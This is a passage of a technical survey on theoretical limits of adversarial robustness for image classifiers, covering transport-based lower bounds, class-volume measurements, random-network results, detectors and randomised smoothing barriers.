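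Two Gaussian clusters, one for each class, illustrate the problem. For small error rates, the slowest-growing region is the part of one cluster farthest from the other class. Any sensible classifier would get the examples there right and make its mistakes near the boundary.

Suppose each cluster has standard deviation 1, their centres are 4 apart, and a classifier mislabels 2% of the examples. Changes of length 1 put 11% of the examples at risk if the errors are all at the far end of one cluster, and 21% if they lie in a thin strip along the boundary.

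To find out where mistakes on photographs are plausible, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label).

If 70% of people call an image officially labeled "cat" a cat and 20% call it a dog, its uncertainty is 0.5. A score of 0 means everyone agreed with the official label, 1 means another label was equally popular, and 2 means everyone chose the same other label.

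More than 80% of the images have uncertainty scores below 0.1. The images that leading hardened networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, and more accurate networks tended to err on more uncertain images. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search for slow-growing regions but required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

For changes of 8/255 and a clean error rate of about 8%, this lowered the estimate of intrinsic robustness from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

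The true limit may be higher than the 82% that Zhang and Evans describe as the most one can hope for. Their method searches only among unions of boxes and balls, and a better region that meets the same requirement would raise the figure. Boxes had already worked poorly in the search without labels, and this search had only 5,000 images to learn from. Part of the drop from 90% may therefore come from the method.

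The requirement is fairly loose. A region meets it if one image in ten scores 1.7 and the rest score 0, so most errors can still be on images that everyone finds easy. The requirement also reflects the errors of existing networks, and a future network might make different ones.

Another of their experiments suggests that ambiguous images account for only a small part of the problem. They let a hardened network decline to label the 2% of images with uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all images to 60.4% on the remaining ones. It would have reached 60.7% if the network had failed on every image it declined, so the network had been failing on nearly all of them. But about 40% of the remaining images were still vulnerable.

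### Images that no classifier can get right together

Another approach uses the labels from the start and does not assume a minimum error rate. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a horse are at most 2e apart. Then at most one of them can be safe from changes of length e, because an attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact limit for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, moving an example of one class onto an example of the other costs nothing if an attacker can make them identical, and 1 otherwise. They proved that

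lowest possible error under attack = (1 − transport cost)/2.

For a finite collection, this amounts to pairing as many conflicting images as possible, using each image at most once. If 2,000 cats and 2,000 horses form at most 400 such pairs, every classifier must fail on at least 400 of the 4,000 images, or 10%. Some classifier achieves this limit because, by a theorem of König and Egerváry, removing one suitably chosen image from each pair leaves no conflicts among the remaining images.

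The theorem also covers whole distributions. For two Gaussian classes with the same spread, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that a flat boundary is best, but its direction can depend on the size of the attack. For example, suppose every value has standard deviation 1, one value averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, and a hundred others average 0.1 and −0.1. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.1 can erase the difference between the classes in those hundred values.

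| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack, uses all 101 values | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Best under attack, uses only the strong value | 15.9% | 18.4% |

No classifier can do better than 18.4% under this attack, even though neither class is small or confined to part of the space. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further explicit limits by combining transport with the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

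Bhagoji and colleagues then computed the lower limit on error for 2,000 training images from each of two classes, using the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST and cats and horses from CIFAR-10. In the largest-change norm, the limit on CIFAR-10 was zero for changes up to about 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, whereas defences at the time had managed at most 0.1. For Euclidean changes, the hardened networks had higher error than the limit, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging for changes longer than 1.5.

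They infer that the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated than the digits, because changes must be much longer to reduce the best possible accuracy to chance. But a finite sample can make classes look separate when they are not. For example, no classifier can tell apart the dusk and dawn classes from earlier. Yet in samples of 2,000 images each, even the closest dusk and dawn images would be about 2.1 apart at the size of CIFAR-10 images, so the computed limit would be zero for all changes up to length 1.

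On average, the limit for a sample is no higher than the true limit for the distribution, so a large value is evidence that robustness is impossible. A value of zero shows only that some classifier can be robust on those images. The half-space estimate does not have this weakness, because Prescott and colleagues tested it on new images. According to *It Is All About Data*, researchers have no standard way to measure the separation between classes in a real dataset.

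### More than two classes

With three or more classes, an attacker may be able to turn images from several of them into the same image. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) represent these conflicts as a network in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. (Sihui Dai is not one of the two Dais named earlier.) They let the classifier choose labels at random and give each image a probability of being classified correctly under attack. If images from different classes can all be turned into the same image, their probabilities can add up to at most 1. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the highest possible average probability.

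Suppose three equally common images, each from a different class, form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and an attacker can move each image a distance of up to e. Below e = 0.5, the attacker cannot move any two images to the same point. From 0.5 to about 0.577, the attacker can move any two to the same point but not all three, and a classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels is right half the time. Above 0.577, the attacker can move all three to the same point, and no classifier is right more than a third of the time.

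These larger groups matter little for real images at moderate sizes of change. On the CIFAR-10 training set, at length 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million of four, but including them did not change the limit. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, developed faster algorithms based on transport between many classes at once. Using 100 images per class from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that groups of three made almost no difference when the lowest possible error was below about 30%. Leaving out larger groups can only lower the computed limit, so it remains a valid lower bound on the error for those images.

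Dai and colleagues compared the limits with the best networks on a public leaderboard for which someone had proved a level of robustness.

| Images | Length of change | Error of the best certified network | Lowest possible error on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

The zeros do not show that a classifier could reach these levels on new photographs. It is fairer to compare them with networks' error on their own training images. Dai and colleagues trained a hardened network to tell planes, birds and ships apart. Its error under attack was about 60%, although the lowest possible error on the training images was close to zero for changes of that size.

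Neither concentration of measure nor overlap between the classes can explain this failure, because the nearest-photograph classifier described earlier would withstand the attack on the training images. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent a good enough classifier, or that training may fail to find one. Larger networks were slightly more robust to small changes to an image, but no more robust to larger changes.

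## Measured class volumes as resolution rises

MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, so measurements on them do not show what happens as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large pictures to several sizes and estimated, at each size, how much of image space a class fills and how easily networks are fooled. The classes filled so little of the space that the cube theorem gives no information about them, yet the networks became easier to fool as resolution rose.

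They used the same three collections as in their comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks. One has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and another has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. The third has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, all given the same 100 prompts. Each picture appears at every size, so its content changes only through the detail that shrinking removes.

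### Drawing a box around a class

The researchers estimated a class's volume by drawing a box around all its images. Suppose an image has only two values, each ranging from 0 to 1, and they never differ by more than 0.1. A box with sides parallel to the axes has area 1, but a box turned to follow the diagonal has area 0.2. For real images, they lined the box up with the principal components of the class. They then converted its volume to a rate per value:

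λ = −ln(volume)/N.

A class has the same volume as a box that covers a fraction e^−λ of every value's range. The turned box in the example has λ = 0.80, so its volume equals that of a box covering 45% of each range.

The method needs more images than there are values in each image. The 300 photographs of one kind of seed differ in at most 299 independent directions, so any box fitted to them alone has zero volume. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Even so, they could measure volumes only up to 96 by 96 pixels, where each image has N = 27,648 values.

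| Pictures | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Seeds, whole collection | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food, whole collection | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| AI-generated, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| AI-generated, whole collection | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

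As N grows, the volume shrinks faster than exponentially because λ also rises. A seed class with the average rate fills about 10^−1,067 of image space at 32 by 32 and 10^−34,900 at 96 by 96.

The classes are small mainly because pictures of any kind are rare in image space. For AI-generated pictures at 64 by 64, a box around the whole collection has a rate of 1.87, compared with 2.02 for the average class. The small class volumes therefore do not show that the classes are far apart.

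### What the volumes mean for the cube theorem

The cube theorem is informative only if the mean squared error γ exceeds about ln(1/s)/π, where s is the share of each value's range that a class occupies. Here s = e^−λ, so γ must exceed about λ/π.

Seeds at 64 by 64 have an average λ of 1.82, so γ has to exceed 0.58. This threshold is 0.50 at 32 by 32 and 0.96 at 96 by 96. The typical change per value is the square root of γ, so at 64 by 64 it has to exceed 0.76 of the full range, or 194 brightness levels. Two random static images differ by only 0.41 on the same measure.

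Attacks on trained networks need far smaller changes. The most robust seed network at 64 by 64 failed on 90% of images at a typical change of 0.026. The theorem would give information at that size only if λ were about 0.002, which means the class would have to use 99.8% of every value's range.

### How far to trust the estimates

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the altered copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of each class. The copies can bias the volume up or down. Rotating a picture adds variation and widens the box, while compressing it removes fine detail and narrows the box. A new seed photograph might also fall outside a box built from 300 originals.

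Some of the rise in λ is a sampling effect. At 96 by 96, the 30,000 images barely outnumber the 27,648 values, which makes the narrowest sides of the box too short. For independent Gaussian data, random-matrix theory predicts an error in λ of about 0.03 at 32 by 32 and 0.39 at 96 by 96. That would account for about a sixth of the rise for seeds. The true error is probably larger, because 100 copies of one photograph are far from independent.

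The rate also depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, a λ of 1.82 would become −3.72. The 0 to 1 scale is the right one for the cube theorem. Even on that scale, λ cannot be read as the constant e in Pal and colleagues' definition of a localised class. That constant is also the size of the perturbation a classifier must withstand inside a ball of radius 1, and 1.82 is nearly the ball's diameter.

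These problems do not make the cube theorem informative at the sizes of change that fool networks, because the estimate of λ would have to be several hundred times too high for that. But λ can rise without making better robustness possible. For example, enlarging a picture by copying its pixels, as in big MNIST, makes λ infinite without changing the best possible robustness per value. Part of the measured rise probably has a similar cause, since neighbouring pixels become more alike when the same picture has a higher resolution.

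### Attacks on 192 networks

For the attacks, the researchers used image sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four network designs, four treatments, four image sizes and three image collections. Three designs were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The fourth added a small classifier to CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. The treatments were ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and noise removal from the input.

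The attack altered each image in small steps until the network labeled it differently. For the most robust network at each size, the table gives the mean squared error that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This error is converted to a typical change in brightness levels.

| Pictures | 64 by 64 | 128 by 128 | 256 by 256 | 400 by 400 | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
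| Seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 15-fold |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6-fold |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 22-fold |

Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases. The fall in squared error for seeds depends heavily on one unusually robust network at 64 by 64. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at the other three sizes, and the squared error for that network fell less than 6-fold.

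Larger images have more values, so a smaller change per value can still add up to a longer total change. Between the smallest and largest image sizes, the Euclidean length of the change needed rose from 2.9 to 4.6 for seeds, from 2.0 to 5.2 for food and from 0.9 to 1.3 for AI-generated pictures. The number of values, N, grew 39-fold, so the mean squared error would have fallen by the same factor if the length had stayed constant.

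The smallest changes may be hard to use in practice. If a change shifts every value by less than half a brightness level, saving the image with 8 bits per value erases the change.

Adversarial training may have protected larger images less. The attack used in training took at most 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If the step size is a Euclidean length, as is usual for this attack, it could move an image a distance of at most 2 at every resolution. Spread evenly across the image, that is about 4.6 brightness levels per value at 64 by 64 but only 0.7 at 400 by 400. Weaker protection from adversarial training cannot explain the same trend in networks trained without it.

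The results for the CLIP networks show that the number of input values is not the only cause. The researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 for CLIP, so it always received 150,528 values. The squared error needed to fool the undefended version still fell 6.5-fold for food and 26-fold for AI-generated pictures between the smallest and largest original sizes. Larger originals contain finer detail, which networks may learn to rely on.

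Attacks aimed at a chosen label also became easier. The next table gives the typical change per value, in brightness levels, that was enough for 90% of attacks on the most robust networks to succeed.

| Pictures | Average target, 64 by 64 | Average target, 400 by 400 | Hardest target, 64 by 64 | Hardest target, 400 by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 12.9 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| Food | 8.5 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 4.0 |
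| AI-generated | 4.0 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.2 |

The squared error required for an average target fell 26-fold for seeds, 7.5-fold for food and 19-fold for AI-generated pictures. The researchers also tested every pair of original and target classes and found none for which the attack was practically unattainable.

### The trend is not a limit on all classifiers

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the networks. The averaging argument for big MNIST narrows the possibilities, because a network for 64 by 64 images can classify 256 by 256 images if block averaging is applied first, and it remains at least as robust per value.

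For seeds, such a classifier should withstand typical changes of up to about 6.6 levels as well as the small network does. The best network trained directly on 256 by 256 images failed on 90% of images at 2.2 levels. The comparison is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation, which differs slightly from averaging. The combined classifier also loses fine detail, and networks for smaller images were typically less accurate on unattacked images.

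More pixels therefore do not lower the robustness per value possible at the small network's accuracy. The cause must be in the networks, including how they learn to use the extra detail.

### Many small weights add up

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, also look for the cause in the networks. They start with a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight and adds the results. Before training, designers usually choose random weights with a typical size of 1/√N, so the output is about the same size for any N.

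An attacker can shift every input by a small amount e, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. The effects then add up to about e√N, where N is the number of inputs, instead of cancelling out. Since √N is 111 for a 64 by 64 colour image and 693 for a 400 by 400 one, the same shift has about six times the effect on the larger image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that sensitivity grows in the same way in untrained networks of most common designs.

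To test whether this still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 by 256 by copying pixels and trained a separate network for each size. As in the big MNIST test, networks with ordinary training became more vulnerable as the images grew, and here vulnerability rose roughly in proportion to √N. Stronger adversarial training weakened this effect and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then. The attacks in this test changed each value by at most about a fifth of a brightness level.

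Another experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes, where larger versions contain real extra detail. Adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on full-size pictures than on shrunken ones. High resolution can therefore help if the training is suitable.

Resizing does not always have such a regular effect. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) describes tests on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images resized by interpolation. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but under every attack except one, it was also worse when the images were very small.

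### Networks with random weights

Most impossibility theorems fix the classifier and consider a random image, but another series of results fixes the image and considers a network with random weights. In the simplest example, the network is a single neuron whose weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√N, and the sign of its output determines the label. For an image of length √N, the output follows a standard normal distribution, and a change of length 1 in the best direction shifts it by about 1. A change of length 0.67 is therefore enough to flip the label for half of all such networks, and 2.58 is enough for 99%. These distances are the same as for a random Gaussian image and a fixed flat boundary.

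*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended this to ReLU networks of several layers, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0. For most choices of weights, an attack succeeds with a change equal to the image's length divided by √N, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for any distribution of images, even where a robust classifier exists, so the classes can be tiny and well separated.

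Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step in the direction in which the output changes fastest is enough to find an adversarial example. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that this also works for deeper networks, because near a typical image a random network is almost linear and so behaves much like the single neuron. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on the networks' width and needed near-linearity only along the direction of the attack. Montanari and Wu also point out that isoperimetry explains why adversarial examples are common but not why simple attacks find them so easily.

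These results cover networks in which every unit in a layer is connected to every unit in the next. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks by applying an isoperimetric inequality to rotations. At each position, an image has a list of values called channels, such as red, green and blue. Rotating these lists has the same effect on the output as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction. Because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the network's output on a fixed image has the same distribution as its output on a randomly rotated copy.

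Suppose the network gives each of its two labels to a substantial share of the rotated copies. If we slightly expand the set of copies with either label, it covers nearly all the copies, so a random copy is almost always close to an image with the other label. Rotating both images back gives an adversarial example for the original image, though the proof does not show how to find it.

The guarantee is useful only if there are many channels, and a colour photograph has three. A network can have more if it first cuts a 224 by 224 photograph into 196 separate patches and treats the 768 values in each patch as channels. If the patches are unrelated, then for one family of activation functions the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that a change of about 5% of the image's length is enough to change its class. The figure is 47% if all the patches are identical, and photographs fall somewhere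 between these two cases.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the distance to about the image's length divided by √N, for images without many values near zero. They also showed that a single step finds the change with at least 95% probability. Their proof requires the number of input channels to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. This logarithm is about 11 for a 224 by 224 image, so the theorem probably does not cover ordinary three-channel colour input.

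| Result | Random networks covered | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | each layer much narrower than the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | width not exponential in N |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU, several layers | fixed depth, widths not too different |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, any width | holds in the limit of large N and width |
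| Daniely | convolutional | many input channels, no method of attack |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, smooth activation | fixed depth, many input channels |

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random network has no adversarial examples if its number of layers grows fast enough with N, because it then gives nearly the same output for every image. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find for untrained networks of moderate depth. This distance changed with N as their theory predicted, in both fully connected and convolutional networks.

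### Do trained networks behave like random ones?

Training changes the weights, so none of these proofs applies to a trained network. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell even digits from odd ones, using MNIST images scaled to length 28. For most images, they found an adversarial example within a few units. The theory for random networks predicts a distance of about 1.

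The attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues allow a similar comparison. An image's length grows like √N, so the theory predicts that the length of a successful change stays about the same at every resolution. For undefended networks on food and AI-generated pictures, changes of length 0.13 to 0.41 were enough to fool them on 90% of images at 64 by 64. At 400 by 400, where the images are about six times longer, the range was 0.15 to 0.91. This roughly fits the prediction, but the cube theorem also predicts a constant length for classes that are spread out, so the pattern alone does not identify the cause.

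### Directions that the training images leave free

The tiny volumes of image classes may contribute to the fragility of trained networks. If the images vary in only a few directions, training gives a network little information about how to respond to changes in the others. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, study the gap between N, the number of values in an image, and the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the images vary locally. Their estimates of the intrinsic dimension range from about 13 to 38 for MNIST, where N is 784, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, where N is 3,072.

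One proven result applies to two-layer networks after training has converged. The data consist of clusters that each vary in a few directions, and each cluster also has a small random offset in all N values. Because the offset helps the network recognise the training clusters, the network learns to respond to directions that carry no information about the class. An attacker can then change the label by moving an image in those directions.

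As the gap grows, the largest change to any single value can shrink towards zero, while the Euclidean length of the attack levels off. These are upper limits on the smallest successful attack. The proof assumes the clusters are nearly at right angles to one another, and it does not show that photographs have such offsets.

Experiments support the broader idea. Haldar and colleagues added a plain grey border, which contains no information, to MNIST digits, and networks trained on the padded digits were easier to fool. The researchers also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three image sizes. The number of values in each image rose from 12,288 at 64 by 64 pixels to 307,200 at 320 by 320, but one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The networks became more vulnerable as the image size increased.

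Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap, because attacked images vary in every direction. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, strong adversarial training removed the effect of resolution. The adversarially trained networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still became easier to fool at higher resolution, but their training may have used changes that were too small per value at the larger sizes. Repeating the experiment with the same change per value at every size would help settle this.

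## What the theorems forbid and permit in a defence

A defence can change how a network learns, what it receives as input or when it declines to answer. The complete system still assigns labels to images, so theorems about arbitrary classifiers apply to it. How much the theorems restrict a defence depends on whether it has to protect only real images or images of static as well.

### Refusing to answer

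Shafahi and colleagues name a "don't know" label as one possible way around their theorems. If a classifier labels only images that resemble real examples, its labelled regions can be tiny and far apart. By Theorem 1, an attacker can still move most images out of a labelled region with small changes, but the theorem does not determine whether those images end up with a wrong label or with none. A "don't know" may be harmless for a face-recognition lock, which stays shut, but not for a car that has to recognise a stop sign.

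Suppose a photograph of an ox and one of a traffic light are 30 apart in Euclidean distance. A classifier that gives each image the label of the nearer photograph can resist changes to the ox photograph up to length 15. If it also refuses to label any image more than 5 away from both photographs, an attacker needs a change of length 25 to get the label "traffic light". Lowering the limit further would raise that length toward 30, but the classifier would then refuse most new photographs of oxen.

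Refusing can therefore almost double the distance to a wrong label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it can never do better. In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to label an image. It is robust on an example at distance e if it labels the original correctly and, for every image within e, either gives the right label or refuses.

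The proof turns such a detector into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance e/2. If the detector labels an image, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within e/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. When an attacker has moved the original by at most e/2, the search always succeeds, because the original is within the search distance. Any image it finds is within e of the original, so its label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

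A limit on classifiers at one distance therefore also applies to detectors at twice that distance. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with 101 values, every classifier has an error of at least 18.4% when an attacker can shift every value by 0.1, so every detector has at least that error when the attacker can shift every value by 0.2.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance e/2 yields a detector robust at distance e. The detector refuses any image within e/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This rule also excludes some unaltered images, so the detector's accuracy on unaltered images drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

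Both constructions need a search that is intractable for neural networks, so a fast detector does not give us a fast robust classifier. Tramèr uses the first construction to check whether published claims are plausible. Of 14 published detectors, 12 have claims that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows some of these claims.

| Images | Change the detector should handle | Claimed accuracy with refusals | Best classifier at half that change |
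|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | length 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per value | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per value | 76% | 30% |

Only the claim in the third row is plausible by this test. Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors. One paper claimed 74% accuracy for an MNIST detector against changes of length 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

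Results with proven robustness closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

### Compression, fewer bits and smaller images

Some defences compress an image, round its values or shrink it before a network labels it. The preprocessing and the network together still give every original image one label, so they form a classifier on the original image space. Theorem 1 applies to this classifier as it would to the network alone.

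Rounding can even make a system easier to attack. Suppose a system rounds every 8-bit value to black or white and then labels an image by whether most of its values are white. This is the counting rule from earlier, which an attacker can defeat by raising about 500 values by one level each. That change has a Euclidean length of only 0.09, whereas defeating the brightness classifier, which does not round, takes a change of length 1.07. The bit-depth theorem's higher limits for coarse images apply only if the attacker must also submit coarse images.

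Rounding works much better on images whose values stay away from the threshold. On a clean scanned page, every ink pixel might have a value below 0.1 and every paper pixel a value above 0.9. Rounding at 0.5 then removes the effect of any change of less than 0.4 per value. This does not contradict the theorem, because scanned pages are a negligible share of all images.

Black-and-white input does not guarantee robustness. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) proves that some ten-label classifier has, in every class, at least one image that keeps its label when many pixels change, about 12,300 of the 50,176 in a 224 by 224 image by the paper's formula. Yet the paper's attacks fooled practical classifiers by changing only a small number of pixels.

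Shafahi and colleagues suggest that reducing the number of values in each image could increase robustness if it doesn't raise the peak density much or reduce accuracy. Shrinking images removes some attacks. If an attacker raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by two levels in a checkerboard pattern, averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cancels the change. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can shift all 16 pixels in a block by the same amount, which averaging does not weaken. Any lasting gain has to come from a network that handles small images better, as the networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did. In their tests, compression and noise removal rarely helped as much as adversarial training.

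### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier a robustness guarantee. It makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the answer stays the same under every change of Euclidean length less than

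(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The worst case is again a half-space. Moving the image by e can lower the top label's probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − e/σ) and raise the runner-up's to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + e/σ). These bounds are equal when e is the distance in the formula. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the guaranteed distance is 1.16 for images of any size.

Theorem 1 still applies to the smoothed classifier. The classifier's guarantee is close to zero for images whose noisy copies split almost evenly between two labels, and a class region can consist mostly of such images. The guarantee may be much stronger for real photographs.

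#### The barrier for the largest-change norm

Many benchmarks limit how much an attack can change any single value in an image. Shifting all N values by e is a Euclidean change of e√N, so a Euclidean guarantee of r covers these attacks only up to a change of r/√N per value. The guarantee of 1.16 therefore covers changes of up to 5.3 brightness levels per value in 32 by 32 colour images, but only 0.76 levels in 224 by 224 images.

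Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether another kind of noise could do better. They considered symmetric noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every value. If p₁ is at least one half, no such noise can guarantee a largest change of more than

σ/(2√2 × √N) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

Their proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all the values. Independent noise partly cancels, so the sum varies by only about σ√N. An attacker who shifts every value by e moves the sum by eN, so a very small e is enough to change the most common label.

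The table shows how much noise a defence needs to guarantee robustness to changes of up to eight brightness levels in colour images when p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Image size | Euclidean length of the change | σ needed with Gaussian noise | Least possible σ for any noise of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 224 by 224 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
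| 1,024 by 1,024 | 55.6 | 23.9 | 7.9 |

Uniform static has a standard deviation of only 0.29, so at 224 by 224 the noise would have to be at least six times as strong. Noise spread evenly from −b to b does even worse. Kumar and colleagues showed that it can never guarantee the label against a largest change of 2b/N, no matter how clearly one label wins.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, removed the assumption that noise is added independently to each value. Suppose the guarantee must hold whenever p₁ exceeds p₂ by more than δ, no matter which classifier labels the noisy copies. Then shifting the noise by any permitted change can alter the probability of any event by at most δ. Otherwise, some classifier could tell the shifted noise from the original and change its answer.

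To hide a shift, the noise has to vary a lot in the direction of that shift. The permitted changes form a small cube around the image, whose corners are e√N away. Blum and colleagues found at least N/2 directions, all at right angles to one another, that each lead to a far corner of this cube or of one of its faces. The noise must be strong in all of them. Adding up these requirements gives an average variance per value of at least

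e²N(1 − δ)/(800δ²).

For eight brightness levels, 224 by 224 colour images and δ = 0.5, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.61, about twice that of static. Gaussian noise would need 18, so the constant in the bound is loose, but the required noise grows like √N in both cases. Blum and colleagues conclude that using Gaussian noise and dividing by √N is close to the best that smoothing can do in this norm.

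*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) reaches a similar barrier by treating smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions. A useful method would have to preserve distances between images reasonably well, but for some norms no map can do this in high dimensions.

#### Guarantees that do not use smoothing

The barrier applies to guarantees that must hold for every classifier with the same p₁ and p₂. A particular smoothed network may be far more robust than its guarantee shows, and a proof that uses the network's weights can avoid the barrier. The certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison, which relies on such a proof, reached 33% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

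These proofs have not scaled well to large networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests its method on a seven-layer network. For TinyImageNet, a collection of downsized ImageNet photographs, it allows each value in an image to change by only one brightness level.

### Certificates that use the shape of the data

Smoothing gives each image a guarantee with the same radius in all directions. If a class varies in only a few directions, a classifier can instead tolerate large changes in some directions and small ones in others. Pal and colleagues built such a classifier for classes that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

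The classifier tries to reconstruct an image as a weighted sum of a few training images, with a small error allowed. It then takes a vote among the labels of the training images it used. The mathematics has a geometric form:

1. Take all vectors whose inner product with every training image lies between −1 and 1. They form a polyhedron.
2. Multiply the new image by a fixed number λ and find the nearest point of the polyhedron.
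3. That point lies on one of the polyhedron's faces, and each face corresponds to a particular set of training images. These images vote on the label.

The label cannot change as long as the nearest point stays on the same face. The images that meet this condition form a polyhedron, which can extend without limit in some directions.

A toy example has images with two values and only two training images, an ox at (1, 0) and a traffic light at (0, 1). The polyhedron is then a square in which both values run from −1 to 1. With λ = 10, only the ox image votes whenever the first value is above 0.1 and the second is between −0.1 and 0.1. An attacker can lower the first value of the image (0.8, 0.02) by 0.6 without changing which images vote, but raising the second value by a little over 0.08 gives the traffic light a vote too.

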